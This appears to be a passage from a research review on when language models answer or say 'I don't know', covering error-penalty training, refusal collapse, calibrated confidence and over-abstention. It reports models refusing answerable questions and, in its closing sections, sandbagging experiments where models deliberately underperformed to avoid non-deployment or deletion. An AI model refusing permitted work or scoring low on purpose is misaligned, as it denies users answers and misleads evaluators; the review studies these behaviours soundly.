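Moon also compared the models' decisions on the same question at different thresholds. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 0.5, its estimated chance of being right should be below 50 percent, so it should also decline at 0.9. Under the rubric alone, the models broke this pattern on 13.5 percent of questions on average, and one model did so on 40 percent. A fixed estimate could not produce those decisions, but the stated threshold might have changed the estimate.

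The models might fail because they can't estimate their chances of being correct or because they don't compare the estimate with the threshold. To separate the two, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, the stated chance that the answer was correct (say, 70 percent), and the scoring rule. The model then chose whether to give the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. When Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18. This improvement fits what Wu and colleagues found when they presented the decision separately.

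Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on this scale and Phi-4 scored 0.31, so both made some use of the threshold when given the probability. They hardly used it on ordinary questions, as the table shows. Larger models responded more to the threshold than smaller ones in three of the model families, so these results may understate what the leading models can do. The four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did abstain more as the threshold rose. These studies don't cover the leading models released since the spring of 2026.

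### Leaving the threshold to a program

If models apply a threshold badly, a program can apply it for them, as Wang and colleagues did using the models' stated confidence. In Moon's more careful version, the model judged in a fresh conversation whether each of its answers was true or false. Moon corrected the probability the model assigned to "true" using questions with known answers, then gave the answer only if the corrected probability was above the threshold.

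With this method, the system answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, which is the pattern the open rubric was supposed to produce. It answered 46 percent of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17 percent at 0.75 and 4 percent at 0.9, whereas the models with the added line answered 7 to 9 percent at all three. At 0.5 the system scored clearly higher, mainly because it answered more questions. At the higher thresholds there was little to gain, since these small models had high confidence in few answers, and both methods scored about the same as answering no questions.

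The correction depends on the questions it is learned from. When Moon worked it out on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29 percent of the questions and scored worse than if it had answered none. When Moon worked it out on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the system was too cautious instead, but at a threshold of 0.5 it still did better than the models with the added line.

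## What happens when a model is trained with an error penalty?

Models respond weakly to a penalty that appears only in the question. Developers can instead build the penalty into training through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer.

GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, has the model attempt each question several times, then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose a model abstains once on a question and answers it wrongly three times. With an error penalty of L = 1, the scores are 0, −1, −1 and −1, and their average is −0.75. The abstention is 0.75 above the average and each wrong answer is 0.25 below it, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on this question. Under right-or-wrong grading,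 all four attempts would get the same score, so the algorithm would not make any of them more or less likely.

Now suppose one of the three answers was correct. The scores are 1, 0, −1 and −1, which average −0.25. The correct answer is 1.25 above the average and the abstention is 0.25 above it, so training favors the correct answer most.

### Models that learned to hold back

*TruthRL* (2025) used this reward with L = 1 and compared it with one that gave −1 to both abstentions and errors. It tested models on four benchmarks that require a lot of factual knowledge, with and without retrieved documents. During training with the three-way reward, abstention rose steadily on one group of questions and fell on another. This suggests that the model was learning which questions to skip, rather than just learning to abstain more in general.

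*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) proposes a binary retrieval-augmented reward. The reward is 1 if documents from a search don't contradict the response, and 0 if they do. An abstention contradicts nothing, so the model has a reason to abstain wherever it might be wrong. Models trained this way learned to abstain and gave fewer wrong answers on PopQA.

Mohamadi and colleagues found that leading models almost never abstained when a prompt stated the penalty. They also trained small models with several values of L. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on 3,994 hard competition problems from the MATH collection. The table shows how the resulting models did on 2,538 other problems.

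| L in training | Answering threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

The model trained at L = 1 gave about five fewer wrong answers per hundred problems than the model trained at L = 0, and only about one fewer correct answer. The problems it skipped tended to be ones the L = 0 model couldn't solve; that model got only 34 percent of them right. Going from L = 5 to L = 10 avoided another 2.5 errors per hundred problems but lost 19 correct answers, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is more than about 7.6 points.

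The results were less favorable on medical exam questions, where a 1.7-billion-parameter model was right only half the time when it answered everything. After training at L = 1, 2 and 5, it answered 54, 21 and 7 percent of the questions, and its accuracy on those rose to 59, 76 and 87 percent. At L = 10 it abstained on 99.6 percent of the questions. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that the threshold at L = 10 is 0.91, higher than the accuracy any of their medical models reached on the questions it chose to answer. Abstaining on nearly every question may therefore have been close to the best this model could do.

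Each row of the table is a separate model. A single model that adjusts to whatever penalty the prompt states would be more convenient, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one on prompts whose stated penalty varied at random. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for the separate models. It behaved much like a model trained at the average penalty, 3.6. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, a December 2025 paper by ByteDance researchers, had a similar aim. According to Mohamadi and colleagues, the version of that method that stated a threshold in the prompt didn't adapt to the threshold either.

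The separate models can work in a chain, however, where the strictest model answers first and passes each question it declines to the next strictest. The chain gets 90 percent of the MATH problems right with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem, compared with 91 percent for a majority vote over 16 attempts by the L = 0 model. But the last model in the chain answers nearly everything, so the chain is wrong on about 10 percent of the problems. Leaving that model out lowers the error rate to 6.9 percent.

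### How the models worded their abstentions

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a small model on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and read 44 of its abstentions. In 59 percent of them, the model referred to time or effort, as in "This is taking too long." In 23 percent it wrote that the puzzle was too hard, in 14 percent it had reached a contradiction, and in 5 percent it mentioned having too many cases to check.

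The wording didn't separate abstentions that avoided an error from abstentions on puzzles the model could solve. The model trained at L = 0 solved one seven-islander puzzle on every attempt, while the model trained at L = 10 abstained on 72 percent of its attempts. In one of those abstentions, it followed the same reasoning as the successful model but stopped a step short of the solution, and its output gave the time already spent as the reason for abstaining.

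These statements are weak evidence of why a model abstained. The prompt told it to write "I don't know" if the puzzle seemed too complex or contradictory, or if it couldn't find a clear answer within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and most of the reasons it gave are close to those. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the penalty also led the model to start commenting on difficulty, but in one of their own examples the model trained without a penalty writes "I think I'm stuck here" before guessing. The penalty may have changed what the model did when it was stuck more than whether it noticed that it was stuck.

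The puzzle experiments also came close to failing at L = 10, where the model's abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97 percent around step 80, then fell back to about 10 percent by step 300. At L = 20 the model never recovered and ended up refusing every puzzle.

### How training can end in total refusal

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a penalty can lead to this outcome even when the model could raise its score by answering many questions. A rational agent would compare answering with abstaining on each question separately. Training instead adjusts the model's parameters in small steps towards higher scores, and the model uses the same parameters for every question.

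Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of being right on the easy half of its training questions and a 20 percent chance on the hard half. With an error penalty of L = 4.5, the answering threshold is 0.82, so the model should answer only the easy questions. An easy answer earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 points on average, and a hard one earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 4.5 = −3.4. If the model answers everything, it averages −1.475 points per question. While it can barely tell the two kinds apart, it raises its score by answering fewer questions of both kinds, and it scores 0 if it stops answering altogether. It would average 0.225 by answering only the easy half, but it has to learn to tell the two kinds apart before it stops answering.

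The mathematics shows why silence is hard to leave. Let the model answer with probability

σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)),

where v is a number that training adjusts. If answering a question earns m points on average, the model's average score on it is σ(v) × m. Training changes v in proportion to the slope of that score, which is

σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × m.

The model answers half the time at v = 0, where the slope is 0.25m. At v = −7 it answers about once in 1,100 attempts, and the slope is about 0.0009m, or about 275 times smaller. A model that almost never answers almost never gets the reward for answering an easy question correctly, so training rarely reinforces answering.

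Developers usually add a term to keep the model close to its starting version, which Che and colleagues call an anchor. It subtracts points in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the anchor has strength β and v started at v₀, its pull back towards the start is

β × σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × (v₀ − v).

The last factor grows as the model drifts away, which is desirable in an anchor. But the pull also contains σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), the factor that shrinks the reward's slope, so both forces vanish as the model stops answering. KL divergence isn't symmetric, and measuring it in the opposite direction would preserve the pull, but the standard method doesn't do that.

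Meanwhile the mean reward rises. Che and colleagues prove that the average loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time, so ten times as much training leaves about a tenth of the loss. A developer who watches only the mean reward sees steady improvement. The reward of a model learning to skip only the hard questions would also rise at first, but in the example it would pass zero and approach 0.225. The collapsing model's reward levels off just below zero as its coverage falls towards zero.

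### When the collapse happens

In the cases the theory covers, collapse requires three conditions at once. Answering everything must lose points on average, meaning the model's average accuracy is below the answering threshold. The model must be able to abstain during training. And its decisions on all questions must depend on a shared signal with a limited range. If each question had its own v, the model would return to answering the easy ones, and with a weak anchor it would eventually follow Chow's rule.

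The penalty alone can determine whether the first condition holds. In the example above, average accuracy is 0.55. At L = 1 the threshold is 0.5, so answering everything gives a slightly positive average score and the model doesn't collapse. On harder material, even L = 1 can be too high. Most of the models first tested on AA-Omniscience scored below zero at that penalty. Che and colleagues conclude that if these models decide whether to answer by a sharp confidence cutoff, training them on such questions would at first push them towards refusing.

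To test the theory on a real model, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, mixed so that answering everything would lose points. The model's first token had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal, so they could measure its exact probability of answering. On 500 other questions that the model nearly always got right, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time.

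In a control run, the researchers removed the reward's effect on the hard questions and left everything else the same, and the median stayed at 1.000. The losses on hard questions had therefore stopped the model from answering easy ones. At the end of the collapsed run, the reward gradient was 0 and the anchor gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. At the same step in the control run, the reward gradient was 108.

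In a single run, the larger Qwen2.5-7B eventually recovered. It stopped answering by step 10 and answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900 it began answering again, and its median probability of answering the easy questions returned to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so it still refused many of them. The theory predicts such late recoveries, but a developer who stopped training after a few hundred steps would have a model that refused nearly everything.

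These experiments used one family of models, short factual questions and data chosen to meet the first condition. Che and colleagues haven't tested models that can phrase a refusal freely at any point in a response. Their proofs also don't cover ordinary language models whose answers and refusals share all their parameters, although their experiments used such models.

Mohamadi and colleagues' results show that a model can avoid collapse even when answering every question would lose points on average. Their medical model was right about half the time, so answering everything would have lost about 0.5 points per question at L = 2 and 2 points at L = 5. It still learned to answer some questions, and got most of them right. One possible reason is that it wrote out its reasoning before deciding whether to answer, which may have helped it judge which questions it could answer better than deciding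 at the first token would have.

Che and colleagues accept that TruthRL reduced hallucinations without runaway refusal. They point out that it used an error penalty of 1 (L = 1) and that its training questions may have been easy enough that answering all of them would score better than abstaining. A penalty of 1 also avoids a problem with how some algorithms process scores.

### A penalty of 9 that acts like a penalty of 1

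Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. This division, called group normalization, keeps updates at a similar size whether a question's scores vary a lot or a little, but it can also erase the error penalty.

In a group of 16 attempts with 15 abstentions scoring 0 and one answer scoring r, the average is r/16, so the answer differs from it by 15r/16. The standard deviation is |r| × √15/16. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives √15, or about 3.87, if r is positive and −3.87 if it is negative. The size of r cancels out, so a wrong answer counts −3.87 whether it lost 1 point or 9, and a correct answer counts 3.87.

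A correct answer and an error now have equal weight, as they would at L = 1, so the threshold for answering moves to 50 percent. If the developer has set L to 4.5, the intended threshold is 82 percent, but training pushes a model that rarely answers to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50 percent. An answer with a 70 percent chance of being right loses 0.65 points on average under the developer's own rule.

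The full cancellation occurs only when answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one. When answers are more common, the designed penalty still has some effect and pushes the model to answer less. For questions between the two thresholds, Che and colleagues predict that these pressures balance at an answering rate of roughly one over the group size. Developers usually choose the group size, which is the number of attempts per question, based on cost and stability, but it would then also determine how often the model answers these questions.

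Some algorithms discard groups in which every attempt scored the same and sample new ones until they find variation. This doesn't prevent the collapse, because the reward's expected push per attempt stays the same. Leaving out the division preserves the penalty, and Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide. But the first experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed under an algorithm that also doesn't divide, so omitting the division fixes the moved threshold but doesn't remove the risk of total refusal.

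### A race between improving and abstaining

Che and colleagues mostly treat a model's accuracy as fixed, but training can also make a model better at the task. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show that this improvement can decide the outcome. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where 70.1 percent of the answers it gave were right. Answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the penalty L equals p/(1 − p), which is about 2.34 for p = 0.701. They trained the model for 100 steps at penalties above and below this value.

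| Penalty L | Compared with the critical value | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | one quarter | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 0.8 times | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 1.25 times | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 4 times | 0.90 | 99% or more (two runs) |

Before training, the model abstained on 2 percent of the test problems. After training with a penalty below the critical value, it still answered, but at four times that value it almost completely stopped answering. It even abstained on every test problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Its chance of solving those was probably high enough to justify an answer, so the harder problems must have affected how it treated the easy ones.

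The run at L = 2.9 did not fit a simple reading of the threshold. At the start, an answer averaged 0.701 − 0.299 × 2.93, or about −0.18 points, so training favored abstaining. But the model's accuracy when answering passed 75 percent within 40 steps, and from then on answering scored better on average than abstaining. At 79 percent accuracy, an answer would average about +0.18 points.

A model trained with a penalty above the critical value therefore recovers if its accuracy passes the threshold while it is still answering often. Each loss makes the model less likely to answer, but it also learns from each answer it gives, so once it stops answering, it has nothing left to learn from. At L = 9.4, accuracy when answering reached 80 percent in one run and 77 percent in the other, short of the 90 percent needed. Answers had disappeared from training by step 50 in one run and step 80 in the other.

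A model's accuracy on the problems it answers can also rise because it skips hard ones. To check for this, Bottman and Oblomkov looked at the two runs with the smallest penalty, in which the model answered almost everything. Accuracy still rose from 71 to 79 percent within 40 steps in one run and from 73 to 79 percent within 60 steps in the other, so most of the improvement came from the model getting better at solving problems.

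Bottman and Oblomkov tested the idea more directly on a logic task, where the model could either make a claim for a fixed reward or attempt a refutation, which earned more if a checker accepted it. The fixed reward corresponds to the safe score for "I don't know". In a control version, refutations were rewarded at random, with the same average reward as at the start, so getting better at them didn't earn more. They compared nine matched pairs of runs in which the fixed reward was initially the better choice. With the checker, five of the nine models ended up attempting refutations on most problems, while with random rewards, all nine gave up on refutations. They didn't run this control for abstention.

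The race suggests starting with a generous reward and making it stricter once the model has improved. On a harder version of the logic task, models trained under the strict reward from the start attempted refutations on 20 to 47 percent of the relevant problems after 160 steps. Models first trained under the generous reward did so on 78 to 82 percent. For abstention, a developer could start with a small L and raise it only after the model's accuracy exceeded the new threshold, though these experiments did not test this. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a related method, KARL, whose developers found that under a fixed three-way reward, models began abstaining early in training and kept doing so. KARL lets the model explore before teaching it when to abstain.

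This remedy depends on the model being able to get better at the task. Practice on school math problems improves performance on other school math problems, but learning some strangers' birthdays probably doesn't help a model with other strangers' birthdays. The remedy is therefore less likely to work for a model trained on isolated facts.

### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues solve this by removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c, its estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. Once the model is in use, a program withholds any answer whose c is below the answering threshold, as in Moon's experiment.

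This requires a reward that makes honest confidence pay. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring probabilities under which the best average score goes to a forecaster who reports the true probability. A common one, the Brier score, deducts (1 − c)² points if the answer is correct and c² if it is wrong. When the true probability is p, the average deduction is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p),

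which is smallest when c = p. If p is 0.7, the model loses 0.21 points on average by reporting 0.7, 0.30 by reporting 1 and 0.70 by reporting 0.

The average score changes with c at a rate of 2(p − c), which doesn't contain the vanishing factor σ(v)(1 − σ(v)). If a model's confidence has drifted to 0 on an easy question, training pushes it back up strongly, because the model still answers and the grader still marks the answer.

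A proper scoring rule isn't enough on its own, because it rewards accurate confidence, not correct answers. With c = p, the average deduction is p(1 − p), or 0.21 when p is 0.3. The model could reduce this to 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds 1 point for a correct answer. An honest report then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so the model scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating how likely that is. The paper proves that adding this point to any proper scoring rule with bounded deductions leads to accurate answers and well-calibrated confidence. In its experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while the combined reward improved it.

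*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the limit matters. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, deducts −log c for a correct answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. These deductions can grow without limit. A model that has a 30 percent chance of being right, and reports that chance accurately, would lose 0.61 points on average to the scoring rule and gain 0.3 for correctness, for a total of −0.31. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which would score 0. Under the Brier score, the accurate report earns 0.09 on average, more than the deliberately wrong answer.

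That margin becomes very small on the hardest questions, since p² hardly changes when p is near 0. Che and colleagues recommend making a correct answer worth more than the largest Brier deduction. They gave correctness a weight of 2 when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same mixture of questions that had caused the collapse. Coverage rose from 47 percent to about 80 percent, and accuracy from 43 to 69 percent. The larger 7B model reached 98 percent coverage and 94 percent accuracy in a single run. In these runs, a small program estimated confidence from the model's internal activity. They didn't test whether the result holds when the model states its confidence in words.

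Mohamadi and colleagues tested stated confidence against training abstention directly, and the results favored direct training. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on MATH with a reward like Damani and colleagues', withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold, and compared this model with the models trained at each penalty.

| Penalty L | Confidence threshold: correct / wrong / abstained | Trained to abstain: correct / wrong / abstained | Advantage of training abstention, in points per 100 problems |
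|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7 / 11.3 / 0.0 | 88.5 / 11.4 / 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 87.3 / 7.4 / 5.3 | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.2 | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.3 | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 42.7 / 2.6 / 54.7 | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4 | 18.6 |

Part of the gap comes from coarse confidence reports. Raising the threshold from 0.67 to 0.83 changed almost nothing, so the model hardly ever reported a confidence in between. Raising it from 0.83 to 0.91 removed 41 answers per hundred problems, about 92 percent of which were correct. Their accuracy was slightly above the new threshold, but the model's reported confidence in them was slightly below it. If many of them had a reported confidence of exactly 90 percent, they missed the cutoff by less than one percentage point. Giving all 41 answers would have added about 6 points per hundred problems at L = 10, roughly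 a third of the gap.

The comparison also tests one confidence model at five penalty settings against five models, each trained for one setting. None of the five collapsed, because the L = 0 model was already right 88 percent of the time and even L = 10 requires only 91 percent. Training abstention directly may work better for a developer who has a capable model and one known penalty, and who monitors coverage closely. A confidence report is safer when the penalty is high relative to the model's current accuracy, and it lets the developer change the threshold later without retraining.

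## Do models say "I don't know" when they know?

Training with an error penalty made Che and colleagues' model refuse easy questions that it could still answer. Commercial models also decline questions they can answer, and adding one option to a question is sometimes enough to cause this.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 logic problems. Each problem gives some facts and a conclusion, which the model must judge true or false. Of these problems, 500 came from FLD, a set of computer-generated formal logic, and 500 from FOLIO, which states its facts in everyday language. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered every problem twice, once with only the options "True" and "False" and once with "Unknown" added.

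"Unknown" was never the correct answer to these problems. Adding it as an option lowered the models' average accuracy from 79.4 to 59.5 percent, because they chose it 34.5 percent of the time. On ordinary multiple-choice questions with four options, the same change had little effect, and no model chose "Unknown" more than 7.4 percent of the time.

The word itself hardly mattered, since replacing "Unknown" with "Cerulean" or "Triangular" changed abstention by at most 6.2 percentage points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues call the effect abstention inflation.

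The researchers then took the problems on which a model had chosen "Unknown" and asked them again with only "True" and "False" as options. The models got 66.1 percent right, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. In a separate run, the researchers asked the models whether each abstention was due to their own inability or to a problem that nobody could answer. The models attributed 94.6 to 100 percent of their abstentions to the problem.

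The second result is weaker than it looks. FLD and FOLIO also contain problems whose facts don't settle the conclusion, and "Unknown" is the correct label for those. Choosing "Unknown" in effect already classifies a problem as one of these, so attributing the answer to the problem only repeats that classification. Some of these abstentions may therefore be logical errors rather than withheld answers. Removing the "Unknown" option also gives the model a hint, since it implies that the facts settle the conclusion.

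### What 66 percent means

Suppose a model knows a share α of the answers it withheld and guesses the rest, getting half of those right. Its accuracy when forced to answer is then

P = α + (1 − α)/2, so α = 2P − 1.

With P at 0.661, α is about 0.32. Ling and colleagues call this a lower bound on the share of abstentions where the model knew the answer, but the calculation assumes that every answer is either known or a coin-flip guess. A model that was 66.1 percent sure of every answer would produce the same result without knowing any of them for certain.

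Even if the assumption holds, one correct forced answer is poor evidence that the model knew it. Out of 100 withheld answers, the model would know 32 and guess the other 68, getting 34 of those right. The chance that it knew any given correct answer is therefore 32/66, or about 48 percent. A correct answer is much better evidence when the question has many possible answers. If the questions asked for birthdays, the 68 guesses would produce about 0.2 correct dates, so almost every correct date would come from knowledge.

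The average also hides large differences. Accuracy on the forced answers ranged from 52.5 to 83.4 percent depending on the model and dataset, which puts α between 5 and 67 percent. The lowest figure is for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where it chose "Unknown" 69.4 percent of the time. The forced answers suggest that this model was genuinely uncertain. It was right on about 76 percent of the problems it chose to answer and did no better than chance on the ones it declined, as we would expect from a model that recognized its limits. Ling and colleagues instead present this as their clearest single case against genuine uncertainty, because the model abstained on more problems than it had solved without the "Unknown" option.

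A model with a 66 percent chance of being right raises its expected score by answering only if the error penalty, L, is below about 1.95 points. Ling and colleagues stated no penalty in their prompts, and under right-or-wrong grading the models gave up points by abstaining. A user who would deduct 3 points for an error would have preferred the abstentions.

Ling and colleagues trace the effect mainly to instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of good responses. Tuned versions of small Gemma models chose "Unknown" more often than the base versions, but the gap largely closed in the two biggest models. The researchers suggest that a training example ending in "I don't know" looks the same whether the question had no answer or was just too hard. The model may then learn that abstaining is acceptable whenever the reasoning gets difficult, and do it out of habit even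 though the test doesn't reward it.

### Current models

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *FinCutBench* that much newer models abstained heavily. They used 1,800 four-option questions about financial facts that became public between January and September 2026. The models first had to pick an option. In a second condition, they could also answer "IDK", but were told to do so only when the available information was insufficient.

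| Model | Right when it had to choose | Answered "IDK" | Right when it chose to answer | Estimated accuracy on withheld questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 57.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% | 32% |

The last column follows from the others if each model's correct answers in the second condition were also correct in the first. Guessing would get 25 percent right, so four of the models were mostly withholding guesses. Astra withheld much more than guesses. Its accuracy dropped to a low level by June 2026, so it must have been well above 54 percent on questions about earlier months. Yet even if every answer it gave was about January to May, it declined at least 93 percent of the questions from those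 months. It may have taken "available information" to mean information in the prompt, which contained none.

A model's abstention rate on one test is a poor guide to its rate on another. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, with an option to abstain. GPT-5.6 Sol, which declined 87 percent of the finance questions, abstained on 0.2 percent of these. Astra abstained on 63 percent. The two tests also differed in subject and reasoning settings, so the wording of the option to abstain can't be the whole explanation.

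A model can also decline to answer because it stopped investigating too soon. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests AI agents on questions about changes in land, which they investigate with satellite images and other tools. GPT-6 Astra and two related models often answered "insufficient evidence" to answerable questions after only two or three tool calls, mostly without opening an image. Astra declined 25 questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 12 of those right every time. Forcing Astra to answer immediately would show that it didn't know the answer, but not that it could have found it by investigating further.

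### Answering when there is no answer

Models also make the opposite mistake, answering when they should say "I don't know." *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog, stating the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Others rest on false premises, ask for opinions or concern things nobody knows. For math and science, the researchers deleted the information needed to solve existing problems.

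Results depended heavily on the type of question. Some models abstained almost perfectly on a set of well-known unknowns, but abstention was close to zero on a medical dataset with missing details. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters did about as well on average as one with 8 billion. Reasoning models sometimes noted their uncertainty while working on a problem, then made up the missing detail and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can recognize internally that a problem is unsolvable and still not abstain.

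Those models are now old, and newer ones do better on some tests. On the 12 *EarthRecord* questions that really lacked evidence, ten models abstained in at least 30 of 36 runs. Wilcox and colleagues found much less improvement. When they replaced the correct option with another wrong one, so that abstaining was the only correct response, abstention rose by 5 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol still chose a wrong answer 98 percent of the time. But no expert reviewed the questions, so some of the supposedly wrong options may be defensible.

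Models may make both kinds of mistake partly because abstaining well takes two separate judgments. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that doubt about an answer and doubt about whether the question has an answer require different signals. A model that abstains only when its confidence in an answer is low can therefore still answer a question that has no answer.

### Signals that favor answering or abstaining

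Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, searched ten open models for the components that determine whether they answer. Just before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. The researchers compared the highest score for any word that would begin an answer with the highest score for any word that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". Which score was higher matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6 percent of the time. On average, the answer score was higher for 27 percent of unanswerable questions.

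To find which components were responsible, they attached an adjustable gate to each one. They trained the gates to favor answering on answerable questions and abstaining on the rest, then applied pressure to open or close them all. The components that mattered were those whose gates resisted this pressure, typically about 5 percent of the total. Components that favor answering tend to act early, while those that favor abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

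Strengthening the late components reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but it also raised abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. A small program that used the activity of all these components to decide whether to answer was right 12 percentage points more often than the model, and it reduced abstentions on answerable questions to 12.7 percent. The models therefore contained useful information about when to abstain that they didn't fully use.

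Ling and colleagues also found that the signal for "Unknown" rose mainly in a model's last layers, which they interpret as a late override of a correct answer. Their evidence that the model had the correct answer is weak. When a separate program read the models' reasoning on the problems they declined, 40.6 percent of the texts pointed to the right answer and 37.4 percent to the wrong one. Nguyen and colleagues' study can't settle this, because it separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones without establishing which answers the model knew.

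### Scoring low on purpose

In all these cases, a model could wrongly abstain without gaining anything, whereas strategic refusal requires some benefit to the model. The closest research is on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, usually by giving wrong answers instead of abstaining.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes two early experiments. In one, the prompt instructed a model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and the model complied. In the other, the prompt gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and added that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the questions right. The model scored lower than it did without that warning, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform.

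*Propensities Please* (2026) reports a more recent experiment with the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. Each question came with a note that a high score would be treated as a sign that the model could sabotage research, and the model underperformed on 43 percent of the questions. After the researchers trained it on documents describing evaluations that penalize high performance, the figure rose to 96 percent. A model can evidently learn a reason to score low from its training text, although in this experiment the questions still included the note that prompted it.

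Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, object that experiments like these may create the behavior they report. They compare the experiments to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. Similarly, a model that underperforms after reading that it should may just be following instructions.

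The objection applies fully to the setup in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026). Its prompt threatened the model with deletion if it showed dangerous knowledge, suggested giving incorrect answers to avoid this, and supplied one. The objection is weaker when a prompt only describes a consequence, because the model then has to infer that a low score would help. Still, the researchers chose both the consequence and the goal that made it unwelcome. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) argues that underperformance depends far more on the setting a prompt describes than handwritten tests suggest. If so, these percentages are weak evidence of how often models underperform in ordinary use, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

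In these experiments, models withheld answers for a payoff only when the researchers had supplied it. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites the work behind the mathematics experiment as evidence of spontaneous scheming, but there too the model had read about the consequence. Che and colleagues showed that penalizing errors in training can make models refuse questions they can answer, even when no prompt mentions a consequence, but they set the payoffs themselves. Incentives can therefore produce strategic refusal, but nobody has yet shown that released models do it unprompted.

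### Telling unwillingness from inability

Psychologists use true-or-false questions to test people suspected of faking memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 such questions will get about 50 right by guessing. The chance of getting 35 or fewer right is below 1 in 500, so a person who scores that low has probably recognized the correct answers and avoided them.

*Below-Chance Blindness* applied this idea to small language models that were told to underperform. The models tended to favor certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the correct answer. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a Llama model chose option E or F 58 percent of the time. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the positions, a model that chooses by position will score near chance, as would a model that doesn't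 know the answers. So a score at chance doesn't rule out knowledge, though a score far below chance is strong evidence of it.

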